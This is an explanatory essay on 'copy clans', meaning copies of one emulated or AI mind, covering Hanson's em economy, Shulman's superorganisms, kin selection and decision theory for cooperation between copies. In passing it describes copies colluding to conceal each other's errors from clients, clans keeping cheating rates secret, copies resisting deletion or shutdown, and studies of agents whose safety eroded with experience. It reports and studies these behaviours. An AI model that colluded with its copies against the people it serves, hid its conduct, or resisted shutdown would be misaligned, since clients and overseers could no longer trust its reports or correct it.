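# Copy clans: loyalty, self-policing and collective bargaining among copies of one AI or emulated mind

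## What is a copy clan?

A copy clan is the set of all copies that descend from one original mind. The original may be a person whose brain has been scanned and rebuilt in software, or an artificial intelligence that a company has trained. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls a computer emulation of a particular human brain an "em", and defines a clan as "all em copies of the same original human". He expected each clan to invest, answer for wrongs and negotiate over pay as a single unit, in an economy where copies do nearly all the work and biological humans live off what they own. Hanson wrote about emulated people, not trained AI models, which affects how much of his account applies to those models.

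### One original, a million copies

Suppose a woman trains as a lawyer and a company then runs a million copies of her emulated brain. At the moment of copying, each has what Hanson calls "exactly the same memories and mental habits" as the em (emulated mind) it came from, so they all remember the same childhood, know the same cases and hold the same opinions. Their experiences then diverge. By evening one copy has lost a hearing and another has made a friend, and neither remembers the other's day. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumed that nobody could merge two copies once they had diverged, at least in the early period he was describing.

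Copies of one mind can differ in wealth and lifespan. Whoever creates a copy might give it the resources it needs to start, or might lend them, and a copy that cannot repay the loan "goes away", in Hanson's words. Most ems in his scenario are temporary. A "spur" is a copy that starts at the beginning of a working day and, when the day's task is over, either ends or retires to a very slow existence that costs little to run. Spurs are common because they cost less. A copy that works for eight hours and then stops needs only a third as much hardware, per hour worked, as one that also rests for sixteen.

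So two lawyers who were the same person at breakfast may face opposite prospects by lunch, one about to end and the other about to carry on. Hanson thinks ems would regard the ending of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember", and would not call it death. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reviewing the book on his blog Computational Complexity, doubted it: if ems really are emulated humans, they may not want short lives. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying on culture more than on rationality, since a culture can press people into accepting what it needs from them. That is a fair answer for a society that has had time to adapt, and a weaker one for the first generation of copies. (Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, went further and considered groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.)

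### Hanson's em economy

A firm today can buy more machines quickly, but it cannot speed up the production of skilled adults. Once factories can turn out workers as fast as machines, the supply of labour stops being the bottleneck and its price falls. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the resulting wage into parts, which one can write as

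$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + e$$

where $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and $e$ is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. The middle term soon becomes tiny. If training the lawyer cost as much as a hundred years of hardware rent, a million copies would each have to recover less than one hour's rent. What remains is the running cost plus the price of having a rival in the market.

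Hanson estimated that almost all wages would fall to within "roughly a factor of four" of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once companies had scanned about 1,000 humans whose ems compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Pay that only just covers a digital worker's running costs is a subsistence wage, which he compares to the condition of most humans before industry. But an em on such a wage can live in a luxurious virtual house and need never be hungry, although it has to work most of the time. Some ems might also let anyone copy them, and be willing to do any job for the price of the hardware. Other workers could then charge only for the amount by which they outperformed these "open source" ems.

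The same forces shrink the number of originals. An employer that can hire unlimited copies of the best lawyer has little use for the five-hundredth best. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans; in the 2012 talk he supposed that about 300 humans would be the source of most ems. These numbers are guesses about a market that nobody has seen, and they are less reliable than the reasoning behind them, which is that buyers pick the best and copying removes the limit on supply. Having so few originals would also make strangers familiar. You may never have met the worker in front of you, who is, in Hanson's example, "one of seven trillion Georges, but you know George". Outsiders would judge each George by what they had seen of the others, so all the Georges would share a reputation.

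Biological humans can own assets in this economy but cannot earn a living, because ems can do any job for less money. Hanson pointed out that if the world economy doubles every week, an investment portfolio can too, so a small initial stake soon pays for a comfortable life. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) also describes humans living mostly on their investments. Their share of all wealth shrinks, but the amount they own grows fast. He compares these humans to today's retirees, whom the rest of society rarely kills or robs. He told io9 that humans who own nothing "may or may not get charity from other humans".

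Hanson deduces all of this from standard economics, assuming light regulation, strong competition, and emulated brains that engineers can copy and speed up but hardly redesign. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, quotes him as expecting the analysis to inform at least 30% of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10% if one does not take them for granted.

### What a clan would do

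Hanson wrote that ems would trust their clans more than people now trust families or identical twins, and so clans would become "units of finance, liability, politics, labor negotiations, and consumer purchasing". A passage that Slate Star Codex quotes from the book also lists reproduction.

A clan could invest for its members, buy shares in the firms that employ them, and pay for a young em to do something impressive that many older copies can boast about. It could represent all its lawyers when a firm wants to hire ten thousand of them. Spurs are so short-lived that one could commit a fraud and end before anyone could punish it, so Hanson suggested that the law might hold the other copies responsible. A clan could also create more voters by copying its members, and for that sort of reason one em, one vote "works badly". He thought shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the government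 of em firms and cities. A clan could also advise its members on questions such as whom to marry, using the experience of millions of near-identical people.

Hanson thought a clan would have to work to keep its members united. He told the writer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that a clan would want its members "to feel identified with each other and to work together", and might therefore stop them from seeing each other. A member might know its clan only as a voice in its ear. He also admitted that he had struggled to work out how ems would feel about their copies, because no present relationship is much like it. The question matters because every function on his list depends on trust among copies.

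However, he later observed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that industrial societies suppressed family clans even though their members had strong reasons to cooperate, because clans kept people from moving to new places and jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders. On this view, a clan's solidarity also makes its customers wary. He expected em firms and cities to be "especially watchful for clan nepotism" and to avoid depending on any one clan.

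### Where an AI clan begins and ends

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other kinds of AI are halfway to human ability. He told io9 that, at the pace researchers had reported to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. On The Jim Rutt Show, Jim Rutt objected that ordinary software would probably reach human ability before ems arrived, leaving little reason to build them, but Hanson kept roughly the same estimate. Events since then support Rutt's prediction, since trained models now do paid work as software agents and nobody has emulated a human brain.

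Unlike an em, a trained model had no childhood or career, and its makers can alter it far more freely than Hanson allowed for ems. But it is just as easy to copy. A developer trains a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and then runs them on many machines at once. It is harder than with ems to say which of the running copies belong together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in which the AI model Claude spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, with help from several other companies' models. One or more of the AIs breaks into a defence contractor's network. The eighteen Claudes could be counted as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI's goals do not reliably correspond to a model,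 a running instance or a single thread of work. A whole cluster may share one goal, or its members may have conflicting goals.

One can draw the boundary of a copy clan in at least four places. Here, "context" means the conversation and stored memory that a running copy is working from, and "fine-tuning" means further training that changes a model's weights.

| Boundary | Copies inside it | Closest case among ems |
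|---|---|---|
| Same weights and same context | Deployments that match down to the last remembered message | Two ems in the instant after copying |
| Same weights | Every running copy of one trained model, whatever its task | A clan whose members have had different days |
| Same base model, different fine-tuning | Versions that someone has trained further, say for law or for coding | Clan members whom long and different careers have changed |
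| Same developer | All of one company's models, old and new | Graduates of the same school |

A group of AI copies with the same weights is the closest match to Hanson's clan, because separate contexts make the copies differ roughly as separate experiences make ems differ. A fine-tuned version also belongs to the clan because it descends from the same original, though its values may have changed. Two models from one developer may have no weights in common, but customers who see only the company's name will still hold one model's failures against the other. In the story that Arbel and colleagues tell, the logs identify a particular build of Claude, but the responsible party remains unknown because nobody will admit to having sent it.

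Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) that agents which people can copy, branch and fine-tune have no clear locus of identity, and that an agent may not even draw a strict line between itself and others. In their simulations, they tell a model about its counterpart's weights and context separately, since it could in principle care about either.

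Developers can train a model to hold a particular idea of where its self ends. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five versions of each of five openly available models, so that "I" referred to the model's weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about identity, after removing any statement of wishes, intentions or values. They then described another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked the models whether it was them. The original models answered yes in fewer than 1% of responses. The rate was 70% for versions that identified with their weights, 80% for their goal, 83% for their preferences and zero for a single running instance. It was 39% for the family versions, mostly because they described the two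 deployments as parts of one self.

The models' answers carried over to a harder choice. Those that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical deployment, and 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. The models were choosing among labelled options in invented situations, so the results are weak evidence of how they behave at work. The results still suggest that being a copy is not enough to make a model regard other copies as itself. Two of the five definitions also do not depend on descent. A model that identifies with its goal counts any system with that goal as itself, whoever built it, so the resulting group is closer to a party of like-minded systems than to a clan.

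### Who owns the copies

In his list of functions, Hanson also assumes that clans can hold money and make agreements. Supply and demand analysis cannot establish that, because it "doesn't tell you who owns stuff", as he told io9, and so does not show whether ems would be slaves or citizens.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expected most ems to be slaves in effect. He argued that humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and that most humans will not regard ems as human. Employers can select for docility. They can also run a few dozen copies under extreme incentives to find out what that mind can do, then demand the same of every other copy under threat of pain. The sameness that unites a clan thus lets an employer learn about all its members by testing a few. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that the supervision would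 work, because a human owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary fast em only once every three or four years of its life.

Hanson argues that slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit from it. His argument holds best at the bottom of his wage range.

If an em earned four times its running cost, its owner could keep up to three-quarters of its pay, minus its share of the training cost, and a clan has a million such members. Robin Hanson told io9 that high wages were what enticed slavers in the past. A clan that pushed its pay well above subsistence would therefore also make its members more profitable to own.

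With today's AI models, the developer, or whoever runs the weights, collects the fees. Copies of a company's model have no earnings to pool, and the company sets the price. The company also owns the brand, so the copies lose no income when its reputation suffers. Only copies that keep what they earn can bargain for themselves and have a brand of their own.

Arbel and colleagues propose an intermediate arrangement called an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would own it. The AIs would have reason to protect its money because they need computing power to pursue any goal. Perrault and Wilder built a small simulation in which AI instances are closer to independence. Each instance has its own balance of credits, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shuts down permanently if its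 balance falls below zero. The balances are separate, so a clan would still have to decide to pool them.

Where copies do own their earnings, Hanson's account supports two contrasting expectations. The first is that clans would keep their members honest. If customers and courts hold every copy answerable for what one copy does, the clan has a motive to "self-regulate in order to preserve their reputation", as Hanson said in 2012. The million lawyers would then watch each other's work, because all of them could lose their clients over a single fraud. The second expectation, based on the labour negotiations and political coalitions on the same list, is that clans would act together for their own advantage. Lawyers who trust one another enough to share a name can also agree on a fee, as a cartel does, or vote as a bloc for laws that favour them. A human who lives off shares in the firms that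 hire them would have to deal with all million at once.

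## Why would copies of one original trust each other?

A copy might trust another copy of the same original because the two want the same things, because competition between clans favoured copies that help their own clan, because it expects the other to choose as it does, or because it has test results showing how the other behaves. Perrault and Wilder complain that commentary on cooperating AI agents often fails to distinguish such explanations, even though each predicts different behaviour once conditions change.

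### Wanting the same things

Suppose the lawyer with a million copies cares most about clean rivers. Every copy starts out wanting the same rivers to be clean. A copy with spare money can therefore give it to another copy that knows a better use for it, without losing anything it cares about.

If a lawyer cares most about her own survival, her copies start with the same desire, but each copy wants itself to survive. When there is hardware for only one of two copies, both want it, and thinking alike does not help them. Most human originals would have plenty of self-regarding goals like this, as well as plenty of goals that their copies would share. Two copies of the lawyer would agree about whom to vote for, but could still quarrel over which of them stays married to her husband.

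Shulman saw two ways copies might still sacrifice themselves for one another. First, some people might view deletion as forgetting rather than death, which is how Hanson expected ems to view the end of a spur. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. But the question was about a copy that replaces the original, and Shulman recognised that someone who expects to survive as a later copy may still refuse to give way to a copy running beside her. Second, copies might sacrifice themselves for their values. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies took up her projects.

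He also noticed that a selfish original has a reason to make her copies unselfish. Suppose A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both. Later, B will have a chance to give up one unit of something to bring C three. If B cares only about itself, it will refuse, and A's descendants will have two fewer units in total. A therefore does best if B and C each care as much about the other as about itself, and would want to train them that way. But A would still need a way to do this, and the training would have to last after B found out what it had to give up.

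Perrault and Wilder suggest testing whether an agent cares about a copy or only agrees with it by setting the two agents' rewards against each other. An agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep cooperating, while one that helped only because the copy shared its goals should stop. A clan that agrees about rivers may therefore stay united in a campaign about rivers but split over pay. Even in the campaign, copies that have read different reports may disagree about whether to sue or lobby.

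### Helping kin

Worker ants and body cells make sacrifices for their relatives without having any opinions about rivers, and biologists have a condition for when such behaviour spreads. It is Hamilton's rule, after William D. Hamilton. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it, natural selection favours a gene for helping if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. Biologists often count costs and benefits in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a helper that gives up ten offspring must add more than twenty to its sibling's total. Between clones, eleven would do. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of cell suicide among parasites, gives a relatedness of one for an infection that descends from a single clone, and there selection favours altruism whenever the benefit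 exceeds the cost.

Being perfect copies would not by itself make ems more willing to help each other. *The inclusive fitness controversy* defines Hamilton's rule as a condition for a trait to become more common under natural selection. The rule does not describe what any individual wants. An em would start with the motives of a human being, whose ancestors seldom met a clone. Copying the em would raise relatedness to one but would not change those motives. They would change only if clans with helpful members grew over many rounds of copying while other clans shrank.

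It also matters who competes with whom, because relatedness is a comparison with the average competitor. *Sperm Sociality* gives the example of a gene with two equally common versions. Two strangers have the same version with probability 1/2, and two sisters with probability 3/4. Relatedness is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$r = \frac{s - m}{1 - m}$$

$s$ is the chance that the pair share the version, and $m$ is the chance that two random competitors do. For the sisters, $r$ is (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 1/2. For copies, $s$ is 1, so $r$ is 1 as long as some competitors belong to other clans. If all competitors belong to the same clan, $m$ is also 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and selection has no differences to act on.

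Suppose a clan has a thousand members and exactly a thousand machines, with no way to get more. A copy that works overtime so that a clan-mate can afford to run another copy only displaces a third member. The helper has done extra work and the clan is no bigger. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* notes that such local competition also inhibits helping in nature. In some fig wasps, wingless males compete for the females inside the fig where they grew up. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes a comparison of species which found that fighting was fiercer where females were scarce, but did not decline as the males became more closely related.

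A relatedness of one therefore produces altruism only if selection acts on clans, so that helpful clans can expand at the expense of others. In the computer model of *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, very altruistic colonies grew denser, crowded their more selfish neighbours and could drive them extinct. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that Hamilton's rule always predicted the outcome among evolving robots, even though the robots broke several of its simplifying assumptions. Shulman expected similar selection in an em economy. With wages at subsistence, a lineage with a modest advantage in productivity could outbid the rest for hardware, and self-concerned ems that lived on their wages could no longer afford to run. That seems plausible for later generations of ems, but it would not explain altruism in the first clans,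 which would not yet have undergone this selection.

Trained AI models differ because a developer copies the whole set of weights. An instance that takes resources from other copies doesn't produce greedier copies, unless someone trains a new model on its behaviour. So there is little selection for selfishness within such a clan. Developers and customers do select between models, but for the traits they want, which may not include kindness to other copies.

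### Expecting the other copy to choose alike

Two copies with opposed interests and no family feeling might still cooperate if each expects the other to reason as it does. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used, it looks like this:

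| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting earns you more whatever the other player does, since you get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

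Now let the other player be your copy, and let $p$ be the probability that it makes the same choice as you. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, so your own choice counts as evidence about your copy's. The expected payoffs are

$$E(\text{cooperate}) = 3p + 0(1-p) = 3p$$

$$E(\text{defect}) = 1p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

If $p$ is the probability that the two choices match, cooperating is worth $3p$ on average and defecting $5 - 4p$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the choices match 80% of the time, a case that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

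The threshold rises with the reward for defecting alone. If a lone defector got 100 instead of 5, the copies would have to match more than 98% of the time. Two copies of a lawyer who had spent a year apart might trust each other with petty cash but not with a client's fortune.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should defect even against a perfect copy, because only the effects of its act count and its choice cannot affect a copy in another room. Let $q$ be the probability that the other copy cooperates, which is the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting $5q + (1 - q)$, or $1 + 4q$, so defecting is better by $1 + q$ whatever $q$ is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does not cause one.

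Two causal reasoners end up with 1 each, and their critics ask how that is rational. Defenders reply that some situations reward irrational people. They can also accept that it is rational to make yourself cooperative beforehand. This second answer suits copies well, because before the lawyer is copied there is only one mind to train, and what she does to it will affect both copies by ordinary causation. Once the copies exist, neither can make the other loyal. Even a strict causal reasoner could therefore have good grounds to make her future copies loyal before they are created.

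Hofstadter tried the game on people in 1983. He asked twenty friends to each send him one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, as their move against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated they would get \$57 each, and if everyone defected, \$19. Fourteen defected and earned \$43 each, while the six cooperators got \$15 each. He had hoped most would choose C, because he thought pure reasoning must lead everyone to the same answer, just as two children who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. If so, either everyone plays C or everyone plays D, and they all earn more with C. He called players superrational if each relies on the others to be rational and to rely on one another in the same way.

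Hofstadter's friends were clearly not superrational, but cooperation should be easier for copies. They only need to believe that one mind with the same information will reach the same conclusion twice, not that reason is universal. The argument also covers copies whose choices are partly random, as the outputs of AI models usually are. Hofstadter calculated that if both players cooperate with the same probability $x$, each player's expected payoff is $1 + 3x - x^2$. This rises from 1 to 3 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so the best policy for both is always to cooperate.

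A game invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf illustrates a further problem for large clans. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets \$100. If nobody pushes, they all get \$1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If each of the others pushes independently with the same small probability, refraining has the higher expected payoff for twenty people as long as that probability is below about 11%. For a million people, the limit is about 2.3 in a million. A level of trust that is ample for a pair may thus be useless to a large clan if one defector can spoil things for everyone. Hofstadter described how doubt grows in this game, because a player who feels a flicker of it must assume that the others do too, and a copy has especially good reason to assume so.

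In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tried to give a stronger justification for cooperation between copies. In their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results if everything computing that function produced it. They compare two copies to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither affects the other. An agent who follows the theory and imagines defecting must therefore imagine her copy defecting too, so she cooperates.

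An evidential reasoner also cooperates with a twin. The two theories disagree when a correlation does not come from the reasoning itself. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. The standard evidential reasoner refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while the functional reasoner smokes. So a functional reasoner in a clan should rely on her copy only as far as the two are working through the same problem in the same way, not merely because they share a childhood.

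Functional decision theory is disputed. Wolfgang Schwarz's review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces it to the idea that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that evidential reasoners don't vindicate their theory by getting rich in such puzzles, because their success does not generalise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. For a clan, it matters less which theory is correct than which one its members follow. They all start with the original's way of deciding, so a million copies of a committed causal reasoner would start out defecting on one another.

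### Programs that read each other

Copies that are software may be able to read each other's code instead of guessing what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. It requires no goodwill or special theory of rationality. Each player's choice of program causally affects the other program's move, so even a causal reasoner would be willing to use it.

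The equilibrium is also easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one program, the other will defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Two ems would no longer match after one second of separate experience. Later designs depend on the opponent's behaviour instead of its text. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs that are written differently, but never with one that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponent's code to see what it does.

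Few real agents can read each other completely, but much less information can be enough for them to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are, and cooperates if it falls below a threshold. In one example, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3, and the noise adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to the measure. If both agents set their threshold at 1, they always cooperate. If one lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 points on average. But it also looks less like a copy of the other agent, which therefore defects 10% of the time, and the first agent loses 0.3 points on average, more than it gained.

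Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that agents may know little about each other beyond coming from the same family of models. The paper treats this as partial transparency. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs could sustain more cooperation when they could learn more about each other. Members of a clan would start out knowing a lot about each other, but they would need a reliable way to recognise one another, since any outsider would profit from posing as a copy.

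### Testing from a saved state

A clan can also test a few copies to learn about the rest, as Caplan expected employers to do. A saved state is a complete record of a mind at one moment, and its holder can start any number of copies from it. Shulman suggested that one could give such copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and inspect their software directly. A clan might start 10,000 copies of the lawyer, leave each alone with an unguarded client account, and count the thefts. If there are none, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. (It would take about 1.3 million trials without a failure to show that a clan of a million was safe in Wolf's game.) No employer can do this with a human candidate, who would remember the first test during the second.

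Each copy can also predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and predicted six or seven cooperators among the twenty players. There were six, though Buresh himself defected. Being able to predict the others is a reason to trust them only if they will behave well, and a copy that knows it would cheat knows that the others would too.

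The test results describe the saved state, but a copy that has worked for a year since then may have changed. Shulman's superorganisms deal with this by ending each copy after a limited time. A copy might also behave well because it guesses that the unguarded account is a trap. The advantage belongs to whoever holds the saved state, which for today's AI models is normally the developer or anyone who can download the weights. The copies themselves may therefore have less evidence about one another than the company that runs them.

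### What the client can count on

Suppose a human hires two copies of the same lawyer, one to draft a contract and the other to check it. The checker finds an expensive mistake and can report it or keep quiet, knowing that their roles will be reversed next week. If each is tempted to report the other but both are better off when neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call it collusion when both keep quiet. Anything that helps the copies trust each other makes collusion more likely.

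The client cannot rely on the same bonds. Two lawyers who both care about rivers may not care what happens to a shipping company. In Hamilton's rule the client has a relatedness of about zero, so the client's losses carry no weight in selection among clans. Correlated choice does not help either. The client is a stranger, so the lawyer's own choice is no evidence of what the client will do, and even an evidential reasoner will defect. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, functional reasoners also defect against agents that do not share their way of deciding. Tennenholtz's program defects against everything except itself.

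Programs that look for proofs could cooperate with a member of another clan as well as with a copy, provided they can read the other program's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that humans cannot be transparent in that way. Testing could in principle protect outsiders, and Shulman proposed that rival groups might police a treaty with joint teams that include copies from each side. Without such an arrangement, a clan could know exactly how often its members cheat clients and keep the figure secret. It could also use the tests to choose the members who are best at keeping secrets.

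Ems might also inherit a human bias. According to research reviewed in *Nationality dominates gender in decision-making in the Dictator and Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people cooperate more readily with members of their own group, both in laboratory games and outside them. The original's character could still protect the client. If she was scrupulous with strangers, all her copies will be too, at first. But this protection depends on her scruples, since a million copies of a dishonest original could trust one another just as much.

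## Would the loyalty last once copies diverge?

Shulman thought clans could keep their members loyal by deleting them before they had time to change, and that competition would spread the practice. Hanson replied that constant deletion would waste what copies learn, and that ordinary contracts would bring most of the same benefits. Shulman wrote about emulated brains, but in a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to any software that could replace human workers.

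### Shulman's argument

Shulman first argued that deleting copies could raise productivity. People work much better at some moments than others because they get tired, bored or distracted. A clan could save the lawyer's mind at its sharpest, start a copy for each short task, then delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. He thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. Deletion would also make experiments practical. A clan could teach thousands of copies by different methods, copy the best performers to make the next generation, and delete the rest. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, so only a clan whose members accepted deletion could work like this.

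The clan could use the same experiments to learn how to make its members care about each other, as their creator would want. To limit how much experience changes them later, Shulman would replace each copy after a short period with a fresh one from the same tested state.

Competition would then drive out ordinary ems. Suppose an ordinary em earns just enough to rent its hardware, while a superorganism gets 10% more output from the same machine. The superorganism can afford to pay 10% more rent. Once it bids the price up that far, the ordinary em's earnings cover only 91% of its rent and it has to stop running. A government could forbid such clans, but Shulman expected economies to double within weeks, so a country that allowed the clans might soon dominate the others. He also thought that a clan with shared values could protect its profits by limiting its own numbers, without help from the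 courts.

This last step applies to any lasting advantage. If frequent deletion hurts a clan more than it helps, the same competition will eliminate the superorganisms.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that a clan could lose a lot by running only brief copies of a single central em. Copies that do different jobs learn different things. If nobody can merge them again, the clan must choose a central em that is good at the average task, and it may be much worse at each task than a copy that has specialised in it.

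Shulman's partial answer was that if a job takes time to learn, the clan can save a copy after it has learned the material and start each later short task from that saved state. This works well when many copies need the same material, but it does not combine what one copy has learned as a tax lawyer with what another has learned as a divorce lawyer.

Hanson also doubted that a large mind's values can be neatly separated from the rest of it. He suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that stays the same while everything else changes. If minds were like that, a clan could let the lawyer study tax for ten years and restore her original values every night. But a lawyer who defends tenants for years learns whom to believe and what to be angry about, along with facts about landlords. Removing the anger while keeping the facts might be very hard, even for someone who could edit her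 brain.

Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food, and they used it carefully without being devoted to a superorganism. Ems would have an extra advantage, because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The lawyer could accept that each copy will start with a certain sum and end when it can no longer pay its way. Selection would favour ems who accept such an ending peacefully, but Hanson expected this to require much less change than selection for total loyalty. Clans would need property rights against each other anyway, so extending them to members of the same clan would take little extra effort.

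Contracts work well for ending copies on time, since whoever runs the hardware can stop them. They are less useful when nobody can tell whether a copy did its work honestly. A clan whose lawyers handle secrets would still gain from loyalty that a contract could not secure.

Two of Hanson's objections concern loyalty in general. The first is that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility. That is a guess, but a clan able to run Shulman's experiments could test it. The second is that nature and human organisations achieve strong loyalty mainly on a small scale. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation, but even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

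### What experience does to copies

Today's AI agents provide some evidence about drift, because developers can give two copies of a model different experiences and compare them. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a framework for building populations of small language models, lists three ways identical copies come to differ: randomness in their outputs, different inputs, and memories that diverge over time. Starting a fresh copy removes the memories but not the errors that all the copies share, which the paper compares to the calibration error of voltmeters from a single factory. If the lawyer already resented her clients when the clan saved the version of her that it copies, every fresh copy will resent them too.

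Memory alone can change a copy a great deal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents running the same model on simulated social media. Each agent had its own written persona and kept its own notes. The researchers then swapped memories between ordinary agents and an added agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Across twenty pairs, the swap moved an agent's results on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly more than swapping personas did. When two agents also swapped conversation histories and returned to the simulation, each behaved like the other from its next turn. All twenty pairs included the same extreme agent, so more ordinary memories might have weaker effects.

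Even harmless work can make agents behave worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models save lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven agents carried out more of these requests than they had without the lessons. On one test of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer instructions without the lessons had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. The agents had learned how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. No agent returned to its original level of safety as it gained more experience. When the agents also saved lessons about refusing, they behaved more safely but also turned down harmless requests.

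Learning also makes agents more useful, so a clan would not simply ban it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that could update their own instructions, memory or tools with copies that could not. In the runs chosen for the main comparison, the learners completed 47.2% of the later tasks and the others 35.7%. The learners also broke safety rules in 43.9% of those tasks, while the others never did. But the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the learner failed, which exaggerates the difference in safety. Across all 3,435 attempts by each type of agent, including those from the search, the learners failed 1,105 times (about 32%) and the others 833 times (about 24%). Sometimes the useful change was itself the problem, as when one agent wrote a reusable tool that removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

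Neither experiment measured loyalty to other copies. But developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and if a few harmless jobs can weaken those refusals, a clan cannot assume that months of work will leave its members' loyalty intact.

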